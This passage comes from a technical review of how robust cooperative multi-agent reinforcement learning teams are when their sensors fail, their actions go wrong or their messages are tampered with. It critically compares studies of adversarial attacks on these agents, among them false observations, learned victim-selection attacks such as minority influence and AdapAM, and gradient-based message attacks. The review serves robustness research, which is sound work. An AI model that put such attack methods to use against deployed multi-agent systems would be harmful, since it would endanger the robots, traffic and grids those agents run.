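while the worst shift of at most $\epsilon$ per feature changes it by

$$\epsilon\textstyle\sum_k |w_k|$$

With 96 equally weighted features, the worst shift has about 9.8 times the effect of typical noise. A policy that handles random noise well may therefore still fail when the errors reinforce one another.

The greedy disturbance looks for the false reading $\hat{o}$ that changes the policy's action probabilities most. It measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

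$$\max_{\lVert \hat{o}-o \rVert \le \epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{o})\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Here $o$ is the true reading, $p$ is the policy's action distribution given that reading, and $q$ is its action distribution given the false one. The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and large when an action that is common under $p$ is very unlikely under $q$.

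For example, suppose a drone can climb, which avoids a neighbour and earns 10 points, or hold its height, which earns nothing:

| Reading | Climb | Hold | KL divergence | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 8.0 |
| False reading A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 6.0 |
| False reading B | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 9.9 |
| False reading C | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 3.0 |

The greedy criterion picks C, which is also the most harmful reading. If C is outside the budget, the criterion picks B, even though B makes the drone more likely to climb and raises its expected score. This happens because the KL divergence measures how much the policy changes, whether or not the change does any harm. A small maximum divergence is reassuring because a policy that barely changes its actions will lose little at that step, but a large maximum shows only that the policy is sensitive.

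The criterion also needs adapting for MADDPG because its actors output deterministic actions, and the KL divergence between any two different deterministic actions is infinite. One solution is to treat each action as the mean of a Gaussian with fixed variance. The criterion then selects the reading that moves the action furthest.

The third level, the learned disturbance, takes the whole episode into account, so it comes closest to measuring the worst case.

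### What the experiments found

*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) gave an early demonstration that altering one agent's observations can make a whole team lose. The attack targeted a single unit in a StarCraft team trained with QMIX. A learned policy picked the actions that would hurt the team most in the long run, and false observations pushed the unit towards those actions. The team's win rate fell from 98.9 per cent to 0, and its average reward from 20 to 9.4.

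A simpler version of the attack pushed the unit towards the action its own value network rated lowest. This cut the win rate to 7.33 per cent and the reward to 11.63. Training a separate policy to pick the actions therefore added fairly little harm here, although the two versions also used different methods to alter the readings. Lin and colleagues report that false readings did almost as much damage as direct control of the unit's actions.

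The unit's observation had 96 features ranging from −1 to 1, and the total change averaged 8.3. Spread evenly, that would be less than 0.09 per feature, but the method changed features in pairs, so some may have changed much more. The result is evidence of how much damage one misled unit can do, but an ordinary sensor fault is unlikely to produce such a harmful pattern by chance.

Lin and colleagues assumed an adversary with access to the unit's network. Andam and colleagues studied one with much less access. It could alter observations in both of their settings but read them in only one, and it never had access to the policies, actions or rewards. In both settings, the adversary tried to make the agents' readings inconsistent with one another.

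The tests covered 22 tasks, mostly with teams trained with MAPPO: ten grid foraging tasks, six robot warehouse tasks and six StarCraft battles. In six of the foraging tasks, one or both of the two disturbances did at least as much harm as a method that also needed a record of the agents' actions. In two StarCraft battles, the disturbance with access to observations did nearly as much harm as one with full access to the policy. The disturbance without access to observations was less reliable, and in three StarCraft battles it did little more harm than random noise.

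Foraging returns collapsed soonest when all the agents had to collect each piece of food together. This fits the idea that disagreement is especially harmful in tasks that need close coordination, although such tasks would also be sensitive to any other mistake.

Andam and colleagues also point out that a disturbed team may finish its task late instead of failing. In one foraging task, a budget of 0.1 made episodes 6 per cent longer, and a budget of 0.75 made them 286 per cent longer. In several other tasks the increase was identical at the two largest budgets, which suggests that episodes were reaching their time limit. Those figures may include failed episodes as well as slow ones.

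Mingqian Li's StarCraft experiments tested unaimed noise at several strengths. They compared SIGMA with QMIX and with HYGMA, an earlier method that also groups agents but was not designed for noise. The table gives win rates by the standard deviation of the noise:

| Battle | Method | No noise | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | QMIX | 79.9% | 35.6% | 40.0% | 11.9% |
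| | HYGMA | 96.9% | 88.8% | 83.1% | 0.3% |
| | SIGMA | 95.6% | 94.4% | 90.0% | 66.3% |
| 8 marines against 9 | QMIX | 83.1% | 82.3% | 65.9% | 16.3% |
| | HYGMA | 98.5% | 88.1% | 77.5% | 23.8% |
| | SIGMA | 97.2% | 95.0% | 91.9% | 94.4% |

SIGMA's lead at the highest noise level is large, but Mingqian Li calls the results preliminary because each rests on a single training run. Results in two of the rows improve as the noise gets stronger, probably by chance. The comparison with QMIX is also uneven, because SIGMA gives each unit a summary of other units' observations during the battle, while a QMIX unit has only its own. Some of SIGMA's advantage may therefore come from averaging more sensors.

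The 94.4 per cent win rate is also surprising because of the size of the noise. If the features lie between −1 and 1, as in Lin and colleagues' version of the benchmark, noise with a standard deviation of 5 is much larger than the features themselves. Even an average over eight units would have a typical error of about 1.8. The units may have had another source of information, because StarCraft agents also receive a list of available actions, which includes an attack only when the enemy is in range. Observation noise would not change that list. Mingqian Li also shows training curves at this noise level, so the teams had probably learned to work with the noise. The test therefore differs from one that adds noise only after training.

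### When a sensor cuts out

A failed sensor often gives a constant value such as zero instead of a noisy one. This can be worse than noise, because zero may be a valid reading and the policy may not be able to distinguish a failure from a real measurement. A lost radio message is easier to handle in this respect if the receiver can detect the loss.

Akin, Sethi and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Cooperation*, tested two agents in a simulated maze. One agent could see the walls but not the target beacon. The other could hear the beacon but could not see. Both had to reach it within 500 steps. The agents used a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen next and keeps a running estimate of the situation.

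The test zeroed the second agent's audio for half the steps, chosen at random. The full model's success rate fell from 91.4 to 85.2 per cent, while a simpler version's fell from 82.1 to 30.9 per cent. Akin and colleagues attribute the full model's smaller drop to its memory, which can retain an estimate of the beacon's position while the audio is missing.

The paper's comparison does not support that explanation. According to the paper, the simpler version had the same memory and differed only in how it combined the agents' observations. It joined them into one long input, whereas the full model used attention to weight each observation by its relevance at that moment. A more likely explanation is that the full model learned to give less weight to the silent microphone.

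The test was also milder than a real microphone failure. If each step had an independent 50 per cent chance of silence, the longest gap in a typical episode would be about eight steps, whereas a microphone that failed halfway through would leave the agent without sound for 250. The preprint is also weak evidence because its author affiliations and addresses do not match and many of its references are on unrelated subjects.

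### Is there a best policy against false readings?

Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, studied the worst case mathematically. In their model, a state-adversarial Markov game, every agent has its own adversary. The adversary knows the true state $s$ and shows its agent a false state $\rho$ from a permitted set around $s$. The agents act on the false states, but the true state determines the reward and what happens next. If $\pi$ is the agents' joint policy and $\chi$ is the adversaries', the value of starting in $s$ is

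$$V_{\pi,\chi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big], \qquad \bar{V}_\pi(s) = \min_\chi V_{\pi,\chi}(s)$$

where $\bar{V}_\pi(s)$ is the value under the most harmful adversaries. In an ordinary Dec-POMDP, the rule that produces observations is fixed. Here the adversaries can change it to suit the policy.

For any fixed policy with finitely many states and actions, Han and colleagues prove that a most harmful set of adversaries exists. But two common ideas of a best policy can fail:

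- A *totally optimal policy* would have the highest worst-case value in every state at once.
- A *robust total Nash equilibrium* would be a set of policies from which no agent or adversary could gain by changing its own policy alone, whatever the starting state.

In a small invented example, two drones approach a wall with an opening on either the left or the right. The team earns one point for each drone that picks the correct side, and the adversaries can make either side look open. Always going left guarantees two points when the opening is on the left but none when it is on the right, and always going right does the opposite. No policy can guarantee two points in both states, so no policy is totally optimal.

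There is no equilibrium either. In an equilibrium, no drone could gain by changing its policy in either state, so both drones would have to pick the correct side every time. They could do this only by responding to their readings, but then the adversaries would gain by changing those readings.

Han and colleagues propose a *robust agent policy* instead. It maximises the worst-case value averaged over the starting states:

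$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[\bar{V}_\pi(s_0)\big]$$

Averaging over starting states resolves the conflict by giving more weight to the more likely ones. If the opening is on the left 70 per cent of the time, the robust policy is to ignore the sensors and always go left, which earns 1.4 points on average. Following the sensors would earn 2 points if they worked and nothing against the worst adversaries. Full protection therefore lowers the average score by 0.6 points per episode when the sensors work.

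Han and colleagues prove that a robust agent policy always exists when the states and actions are finite, but training may not find it. The proof also does not directly cover drones, whose positions and thrusts vary continuously.

A Nash equilibrium can still exist under stricter assumptions. According to Han and colleagues, He and colleagues proved this in 2023 for adversaries whose policies are bijective, meaning that they map each true state to a unique false state. *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (2023) explains that the proof shows the game is equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game with finite strategies and perfect recall. The bijective condition excludes many ordinary faults. A dead sensor that always reads zero makes every state look the same, and a sensor that saturates at its upper limit does so for all states beyond that limit.

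### Why might MAPPO and HAPPO cope better than MADDPG?

Li and colleagues found no significant difference in overall robustness between the three algorithms they tested, but MAPPO and HAPPO did better than MADDPG when observations were disturbed. They attribute this to the centralised critic, which they say makes learning more efficient and the policy more robust to noisy observations.

A centralised critic alone cannot explain the difference between MADDPG and the other two algorithms, MAPPO and HAPPO, because all three have one. None of them uses its critic after training, so the critic can affect robustness only through the policy it helped to train. The difference could instead come from MAPPO's and HAPPO's limits on each update, their random action choices during training, or MADDPG's use of old experience. It could also come from the test itself, if the greedy disturbance treats policies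 that output a single action differently from those that output action probabilities.

*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) applied the same observation disturbance to MAPPO and QMIX teams in StarCraft. Without the disturbance, both won nearly every battle. With it, MAPPO won 21 of 32 battles and QMIX won 3 when each side had five units. When each side had eleven, MAPPO won 10 and QMIX won none.

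Guo and colleagues suspected that the centralised network used in training made the difference, because the agents' networks had the same structure. But QMIX also trains with a centralised network, which mixes the agents' values, so the presence of such a network cannot explain the gap, although its type might. The agents' outputs also differ in meaning. QMIX's outputs estimate the return from each action, and two actions can have nearly equal estimates, whereas MAPPO's outputs are action preferences, which training pushes apart directly. A small error might reverse a close ranking of values more easily than a strong preference.

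MAPPO does not always come out ahead. Han and colleagues tested it against MADDPG on two particle-world tasks, one in which agents spread out to cover landmarks and one in which they exchange targets. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Task | Algorithm | No noise | Random noise | Learned disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering landmarks | MADDPG | −388.6 | −487.7 | −537.6 |
| | MAPPO | −381.7 | −523.8 | −572.4 |
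| Exchanging targets | MADDPG | −45.8 | −55.8 | −71.7 |
| | MAPPO | −37.6 | −86.5 | −109.3 |

MAPPO was slightly better without noise and worse with it on both tasks. However, Han and colleagues apparently applied the disturbances during training too, so MAPPO may have been worse at learning from noisy data rather than less robust once trained. They also trained their learned disturbance against a different algorithm, so it was not the worst case for either of these two. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that MAPPO's advantage in the Li study holds generally.

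One could test the critic explanation directly by training two versions of MAPPO that differ only in the critic, one with access to all the agents' observations and one limited to each agent's own, and then giving both the same saved set of false readings. Repeating this with MADDPG would show whether a centralised critic helps in general or only with MAPPO's other features.

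## Action noise, and disturbing one agent or the whole team

An action disturbance needs no false reading: the drone's policy correctly chooses to climb, and the drone descends anyway.

Li and colleagues list several physical causes, including sudden outside forces, a robot that weighs slightly more than its simulated model, and an intruder who takes over the controls. Actuator errors, power fluctuations, lost communication or a shortage of computing power can also make an agent act at random. They represent all of these with the mixture introduced earlier:

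$$\tilde{\pi}(a \mid o) = \epsilon\,\hat{\pi}(a \mid o) + (1-\epsilon)\,\pi(a \mid o)$$

Here $\tilde{\pi}$ is the behaviour that results when the disturbing policy $\hat{\pi}$ replaces the trained policy $\pi$ with probability $\epsilon$ at each step.

This describes a controller that glitches now and then well, but it fits other causes less well. If the draws are independent and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the chance that the next ten actions are all wrong is one in ten billion, whereas a jammed motor produces ten wrong actions in a row every time. Extra weight makes every action slightly less effective but doesn't replace any.

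Li and colleagues test lasting actuator errors in voltage control by shifting the agents' actions by up to 0.5 or multiplying them by a factor between 0.4 and 1.2. However, they count these errors as changes to the environment, so their results for action disturbances mostly cover brief faults, except where a learned policy takes over one agent completely.

### Choosing the wrong action

Random, greedy and learned disturbances differ in how they choose the replacement action. In this invented example, drone 2 has three options:

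| Action | Probability under the trained policy | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0.90 | 10 |
| Hold | 0.09 | 2 |
| Descend | 0.01 | 6 |

Without a disturbance, the drone earns 9.24 points on average. A random disturbance with $\epsilon = 0.1$ lowers this to about 8.9. A greedy disturbance that uses the critic picks "hold", which has the lowest value, and lowers the average to about 8.5. Without a critic that rates actions, the greedy disturbance picks the least probable action, "descend", and the average is about 8.9. In this case it does no more harm than a random disturbance, because the least probable action is not the one with the lowest value.

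Differences between algorithms under the greedy disturbance could come from the test as well as from the policies. MADDPG's critic estimates the value of actions, while the critics in MAPPO and HAPPO normally estimate only the value of the state. Under the rule that Li and colleagues describe, the disturbance would replace MADDPG's action with the one that has the lowest estimated value, but would replace MAPPO's and HAPPO's with their own least probable action. For a bell-shaped distribution of thrusts, the least probable action is the thrust furthest from the intended one. Either version could be more harmful, because a critic can be badly wrong about actions that the team rarely tried.

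The learned version draws on single-agent research. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, formulated the single-agent problem as an action-robust Markov decision process and used reinforcement learning to find the worst disturbances. With the mixture above, the robust objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\hat{\pi}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

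The trained policy's objective is to maximise the return of the mixture, and the disturbing policy's objective is to minimise it. In their tests, Li and colleagues solve only the inner minimisation, because they freeze the team before training the disturbing policy.

The advantage of a learned disturbance over a greedy one depends on $\epsilon$. The greedy version picks the action that would be worst if the team then carried on undisturbed, while the best learned version also accounts for later disturbances. When later disturbances are very rare, the two versions should pick nearly the same actions, provided the critic is accurate. A learned adversary that controls an agent at every step can carry out a long plan, such as slowly leading one drone into the path of another.

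### Why did MADDPG hold up better?

Li and colleagues found that MADDPG coped better with action disturbances than MAPPO and HAPPO, the reverse of their result for observation disturbances. They describe it as especially resistant when the disturbance affected a single agent.

Some of the evidence comes from Li and colleagues' analysis of how the severity of a disturbance relates to the link between a team's normal and disturbed returns. For action disturbances, this relationship was weak, with a correlation of 0.37 ($p = 0.19$), but it rose to 0.69 when they left out the MADDPG outliers. They seem to have chosen these outliers after seeing the results. The figures show that MADDPG departs from the general pattern, but they don't measure the size of its advantage.

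They attribute this to MADDPG's persistent exploration noise, which has a default scale of 0.1 for actions between −1 and 1. Late in training, MAPPO and HAPPO agents rarely see the consequences of a wrong action, while MADDPG agents still do.

This is plausible, but seeing the consequences of noise is different from learning to allow for it. Suppose a drone can fly through a narrow gap for 10 points or take a detour for 8. A wrong action in the gap causes a crash, which scores −20. If one action in ten goes wrong there, the gap averages only 7 points, so the detour is better.

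MAPPO learns from returns that include the effects of its own random actions, so it would learn to take the detour while its actions were still that random. The critic in basic MADDPG instead estimates the return if the actor carries out its intended actions, so it would still rate the gap at 10 points even though the drone sometimes crashed there during training. The noise would help MADDPG learn to recover from mistakes, but wouldn't teach it to avoid risky routes.

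By default, however, the critic in the study's version learns from 20 steps of recorded rewards at a time, and those steps include the noise. Unless the software corrects for this, the critic's estimates include some of the reward lost to noisy actions.

The training noise is also much smaller than the test disturbance. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 shifts an action by less than 0.2 about 95 per cent of the time, while a replacement action can shift it by 2, from one end of the range to the other. Training with small errors may still help if it leads to states similar to those the test disturbance causes, but it doesn't directly prepare a team for a full reversal of thrust.

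The study's other results give the explanation only mixed support. More exploration improved robustness for MAPPO and HAPPO, as expected if their nearly fixed action choices were the problem. For MADDPG, the effect of more noise depended on the task, and when Li and colleagues analysed combinations of settings, none of the MADDPG noise levels had a significant effect on robustness. But both analyses pool all types of disturbance, so they could hide a benefit against action disturbances only.

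Li and colleagues also suggest that MADDPG's late-stage policies keep some randomness. According to their software, MADDPG uses different action distributions in training and testing, which suggests that the exploration noise is off during tests. If so, any benefit must come from what the actor learned. To isolate the effect, researchers could train one set of MADDPG teams with constant noise and another with noise that fades to zero, then replace the same actions in both.

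### How many wrong actions does a budget allow?

The study's budgets, 0.1 for all agents and 0.2 for one, allow very different numbers of wrong actions as the team grows. If each of $n$ agents acts wrongly with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the others, the average number of wrong actions per step is $n\epsilon$. The chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-\epsilon)^n$$

The table applies this to four team sizes from the study: the two robot hands, the smallest power grid, the grid of traffic signals and the largest power grid.

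| Disturbance | Wrong actions per step, on average | Chance of at least one | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2 agents at 0.1 | 0.2 | 19% | 1% |
| All of 6 agents at 0.1 | 0.6 | 47% | 11% |
| All of 25 agents at 0.1 | 2.5 | 93% | 73% |
| All of 38 agents at 0.1 | 3.8 | 98% | 90% |
| One agent at 0.2, in any team | 0.2 | 20% | 0% |

With 38 agents, the all-agent test produces 19 times as many wrong actions as the single-agent test. If the larger team does worse under the all-agent test, the reason may simply be the larger number of wrong actions.

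To keep the average at 0.2 wrong actions per step, $\epsilon$ would have to fall to about 0.033 for six agents and 0.005 for 38. This adjustment isolates the effect of scope, so it would suit a researcher asking whether concentrating a given number of errors on one agent is worse than spreading them out. An engineer whose inverters each malfunction 10 per cent of the time would want to keep $\epsilon$ at 0.1, because a larger grid has more faults, but that test would not separate the effect of scope from the effect of more errors.

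Even when the averages are equal, the errors are distributed differently across steps. When one drone makes a mistake, its partner can often move out of the way, but not if both make a mistake at the same step. Independent errors rarely coincide in a team of two, but a gust of wind could strike both drones together. If it did so on 10 per cent of steps, the average would still be 0.2 wrong actions per step, but every disturbed step would involve both drones.

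The main text gives the rate of the learned single-agent disturbance as 0.2, but the appendix gives it as 1. In a two-agent team, the adversary would control a tenth of all actions at the lower rate and half of them at the higher. If the appendix is right, the learned disturbance also acts five times as often as the greedy one, so any extra harm might come from its frequency rather than its planning.

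The observation budget has a similar problem. The text gives it as 0.2, but a sample command in the appendix for a single-agent observation test appears to set it to 0.1. These budget differences are also present in the study's statistical comparison of single-agent and all-agent robustness.

### Which agent, and when?

A budget limits how often an agent goes wrong, but the harm also depends on which agent it is and what the team is doing at the time.

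In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023), Simin Li and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls one agent can train it to push the others towards actions that are bad for the team as a whole. The method is named after minority influence, the social psychology term for a few people changing the views of the majority.

All the agents influence one another, so a change in one victim also changes what the other victims do. The method therefore tries to isolate the attacker's influence on its victims. A second learner, trained alongside the attacker, finds which action by each victim would do the most harm, and the attacker tries to cause those actions. The attacker doesn't need access to the victims' networks. The researchers tested the attack in StarCraft II and Multi-Agent MuJoCo, and describe it as the first to succeed on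 a real robot swarm.

That attack controls the same agent throughout. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdapAM, an attack that can switch victims at every step. AdapAM trains a policy that selects an agent and then a harmful action for it. The policy's reward is the negative of the team's reward.

AdapAM then alters the victim's observation so that the victim takes the chosen action. Because it has no access to the victim's network, it trains stand-in agents to imitate the team and uses them to calculate a small change to the observation that should also work on the real agent.

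Chen and colleagues compared AdapAM with four other methods in eight environments. The table gives the win rates of teams trained with QMIX in two StarCraft battles, with the disturbance acting at every step:

| Disturbance | 8 marines | 27 marines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94% |
| AdapAM: false readings for one unit, chosen anew at each step | 0% | 28% |
| False readings for every unit | 6% | 23% |
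| Minority influence: direct control of one fixed unit | 25% | 39% |
| False readings for one fixed unit | 32% | 47% |

AdapAM did more harm than the minority-influence attack in both battles, even though falsifying a unit's readings is a less powerful form of attack than controlling the unit directly. A likely reason is that the minority-influence attack has a fixed victim, which may be far from the fighting or already dead when its actions would matter most. AdapAM also cut the win rate from 94 per cent to 0 for an eight-marine team trained with ROMANCE, a method that exposes agents to attackers during training.

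The methods differ in how they alter the readings as well as in which units they disturb, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of victim. Chen and colleagues describe the false readings as random when every unit is disturbed, whereas AdapAM disturbs one unit at a time with readings chosen to cause harm. The random disturbance of every unit did more harm than AdapAM only in the two environments with the largest teams, where one victim is a small part of the team. Disturbing every unit with readings chosen to cause harm might have been the most harmful method in all eight environments.

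AdapAM also does not fit the study's division between disturbing one agent and disturbing all of them, because it attacks one agent at a time but can attack every agent during a battle. A team that copes with one permanently faulty member could still fail against it.

The same choices arise when an attacker alters messages instead of sensor readings. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) studied attacks that change some of the messages reaching a single agent. They assumed the attacker had full access to the agents' networks, and asked which messages, agent and moments were most vulnerable.

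Their method scores the message from agent $j$ to agent $i$ by how strongly it affects a loss function $L$, which measures progress towards the attacker's goal:

$$P(o_i, j) = \sum_k \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{ij,k}}\right|$$

Here $o_i$ is everything agent $i$ observes, and $m_{ij,k}$ is the $k$th number in the message. The attack selects the highest-scoring messages for each agent, then picks the agent whose selected messages have the highest total score. It acts only when that total exceeds a threshold.

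Standen and colleagues tested this in five environments: a navigation game, two predator-prey games, and two traffic games in which cars must avoid collisions at junctions. The agents either shared their full observations or used RIAL, a method in which they learn to send short messages of their own. Combining the environments and communication methods with three attack frequencies gave 30 scenarios, and the new methods improved the attack in half of them.

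The larger traffic game had up to 20 cars. The following results are for cars that shared their observations, with attacks on about half the steps:

| How the attack chose its victim and moment | Attacked steps on which the victim's action changed | Reward | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | −28.2 | 0.14 |
| Ratio of the highest to the lowest action value | 100% | −29.4 | 0.16 |
| Gap between the highest and lowest action values | 96% | −188.7 | 15.23 |
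| Message gradient, aiming for the worst action | 99% | −218.4 | 18.03 |

The ratio-based attack changed the victim's action every time it struck, but it had almost no effect on the number of collisions. Counting wrong actions would therefore have been a misleading way to measure the harm. The harm depended on which car was attacked and when, because each car could only stop or go.

The results also show that the loss function matters. When Standen and colleagues used their gradient method with an ordinary loss, which rewards any change of action, the reward fell only to about −31. The mathematics suggests why. Let $d$ be the gap between the values of the better and worse actions. The slopes of the two loss functions with respect to this gap have sizes

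$$\frac{1}{1+e^{d}} \quad\text{(any change)}, \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} \quad\text{(worst action)}$$

These are 0.48 and 0.52 at a gap of 0.1, and 0.007 and 0.993 at a gap of 5. So if the network is about equally sensitive to messages in both cases, the ordinary loss directs the attack to close decisions, where stopping and going are almost equally good. The other loss directs it to moments when the wrong choice is much worse.

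RIAL teams were much harder to harm. In the same traffic game, they averaged 0.16 collisions without an attack and at most 0.67 under any attack. The gradient attacks changed the victim's action on at most 2 per cent of the attacked steps. The learned messages may be robust, or the agents may have made little use of messages. Cutting off the messages would help to distinguish these two explanations.

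Some attacks increased the reward. In the navigation game with shared observations, one attack on a quarter of the steps raised it from its normal 1.56 to 2.04. Standen and colleagues attribute this to policies that had settled on a mediocre strategy, so a forced change of action sometimes led to a better one. The result also means that the action an agent's own network rates lowest isn't always the worst for the team.

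### Tracing a failure to its source

After a failure, an operator needs to know which agent went wrong first, and it may not be the one whose behavior stands out most. For example, if drone 2 slowly drifts off course and drone 1 swerves sharply to avoid it, the swerve is easier to notice than the drift that caused it.

Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, developed a two-stage method for this problem. It first looks for agents whose policies have become unusually sensitive to small changes in what they observe. Let $a_i^*$ be the action agent $i$ currently prefers, and let $C_i(o_i) = -\log \pi_i(a_i^* \mid o_i)$, which is low when the agent strongly prefers it. For a small change $\eta$ in the observation, the method calculates

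$$C_i(o_i+\eta) - \big[C_i(o_i) + \nabla C_i(o_i)^{\top}\eta\big]$$

The expression in brackets is a straight-line prediction of $C_i$ after the change. A large difference means the policy curves sharply at this point, so a small change in the observation could greatly alter the agent's behaviour. The first agent to go well outside its normal range becomes the suspect.

The second stage checks whether another agent caused the problem. It uses a critic to estimate how agent $j$'s action affects the value that agent $i$ can expect. With the critic's value for agent $i$ turned into a cost, let $g$ be the gradient of that cost with respect to $j$'s action, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. When

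$$g^{\top} H g > 0$$

the effect on agent $i$ accelerates as $j$ moves further in the harmful direction. The method adds up the evidence from such moments shortly before the alarm, giving more weight to recent steps and to steps on which $j$'s own policy was unusually sensitive. It then moves from the suspect to the agent with the strongest influence on it, and repeats this until it finds no stronger source.

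In one test with five agents, Shefin and colleagues disturbed agent 3 during steps 5 to 8. The first alarm came from agent 1 at step 7, while agent 3 still looked fairly normal. The second stage found that agents 0, 2 and 3 had all influenced agent 1, and correctly traced the failure to agent 3.

The table gives the share of episodes in which the method found the right agent. HATRPO is a close relative of HAPPO.

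| Task | Algorithm | First alarm | After tracing back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering landmarks, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7% | 98.6% |
| | HATRPO | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Covering landmarks, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1% | 92.8% |
| | HATRPO | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft, 3 agents | MADDPG | 84.0% | 88.2% |
| | HATRPO | 94.8% | 98.3% |

The first alarm was usually right, so the second stage had few errors to correct. It did worst with MADDPG and five agents, correcting only 40 per cent of the cases in which the wrong agent had raised the alarm. Shefin and colleagues attribute MADDPG's lower accuracy to exploration noise, which they say makes its gradients less smooth. If they are right, the noise that may help MADDPG withstand wrong actions also makes its failures harder to trace, but neither study isolated the noise's effect.

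Shefin and colleagues also tested whether their measure of influence identifies dangerous moments. They applied the same disturbance to the same agent twice, once when the measure showed a strong and accelerating influence on a teammate and once when it did not. Chance would make the high-influence disturbance cause the longer instability in 50 per cent of pairs. It did so in 71 to 82 per cent of pairs in the landmark tasks, but in only 55 to 60 per cent in StarCraft.

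The results for reward were weaker still. The supposedly dangerous moment reduced reward more in 48 to 62 per cent of pairs, depending on the task and algorithm. Shefin and colleagues argue that reward doesn't reveal vulnerabilities that their measure detects. But a policy can also become more sensitive without the team doing any worse, so a long period of instability doesn't prove serious harm.

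The method assumes that each failure starts with a single agent, so it does not apply when a disturbance affects the whole team at once. It also needs a critic that takes every agent's action as input. The deployed agents run without this critic, so an operator would have to record the whole team's observations and actions to use the method.

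## Changed dynamics, delays and lost messages

If every drone in a team takes off with a heavier battery than in the simulator, the transition function $\mathcal{P}$ changes for the whole team, even though no drone has a faulty sensor or controller. Late and lost messages don't change the physics, but they make the agents act on out-of-date information.

### Planning for the worst model

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2020) formulates the problem of an inaccurate simulator as a robust Markov game. The designer starts with a nominal model, usually the simulator, and adds an uncertainty set of other models that might be true. An imaginary player called "nature" picks the model in the set that is worst for each agent.

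Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, define the value of a joint policy $\pi$ to agent $i$ as

$$V_i^{\text{robust}}(s) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}_i} V_i^{\pi,P}(s)$$

where the set $\mathcal{U}_i$ contains every model $P$ that stays close to the nominal model $P^0$ for each state $s$ and joint action $\mathbf{a}$:

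$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} \big|P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}) - P^0(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})\big| \le \sigma_i$$

The radius $\sigma_i$ is the share of probability that nature may move from one outcome to another. Suppose a fast route scores 10 points without a crash and −20 with one, and the chance of a crash is 5 per cent. The route is worth 8.5 points on average. With $\sigma = 0.1$, nature can raise the chance of a crash to 15 per cent, which lowers the average to 5.5.

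Suppose a slow route earns 8 points and cannot end in a crash. The set still allows a 10 per cent chance that the drone crashes, so the route's robust value is only 5.2 and the robust policy takes the fast route. Such a set can therefore make a policy guard against physically impossible events.

Nature also chooses separately for each state and joint action. This condition, called rectangularity, allows the worst case to be computed one step at a time. But a drone could then be heavy while climbing and light while descending, so the robust value may be lower than the return of any real drone.

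Zhang and colleagues prove that a robust equilibrium exists if the states and actions are finite and the uncertainty sets are compact (closed and bounded). In such an equilibrium, no agent can improve its worst-case return by changing only its own policy. *Roping in Uncertainty* (2024) proves a similar result for uncertain rewards, including cases where the possible rewards depend on the agents' policies.

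However, an equilibrium is not always good for a cooperative team. Suppose two drones carrying a beam have a worst-case score of 10 points if both go left, 6 if both go right and 0 if they split up. Both going right is an equilibrium because neither drone gains by switching alone.

Agents with the same reward can also disagree if their uncertainty sets differ, since each then plans for a different worst case.

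Shi and colleagues use a game between a fisherman and law enforcement to show how much a small change in the model can matter. The fisherman loses his licence after 100 punishments. One parameter of the model is 0.049 in one city and 0.051 in another. The ordinary equilibrium policy from the first city ends with a revoked licence, while the one from the second leads to no punishment. The robust equilibrium gives consistent results in both. But the players have opposing interests, so the result isn't evidence that cooperative teams are equally sensitive.

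Their algorithm finds an approximate robust equilibrium from a number of simulator samples that grows, apart from constants and logarithms, as

$$\frac{S H^3 \prod_i A_i}{\alpha^2}\,\min\Big\{H, \frac{1}{\sigma_{\min}}\Big\}$$

Here $S$ is the number of states, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $A_i$ is the number of actions available to agent $i$, $\alpha$ is the permitted error and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest radius. Shi and colleagues also prove a lower limit that no algorithm can beat in the hardest games. It has the same form, but with the largest $A_i$ in place of the product. For six agents with five actions each, the product is 15,625 and the largest $A_i$ is 5, so there is a wide gap between the two results.

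A larger uncertainty set can require fewer samples. With 200 steps and $\sigma = 0.1$, the last factor is 10 instead of 200. Nature can move a tenth of the probability to the worst state at every step, so the values of good and bad states are closer together and easier to estimate.

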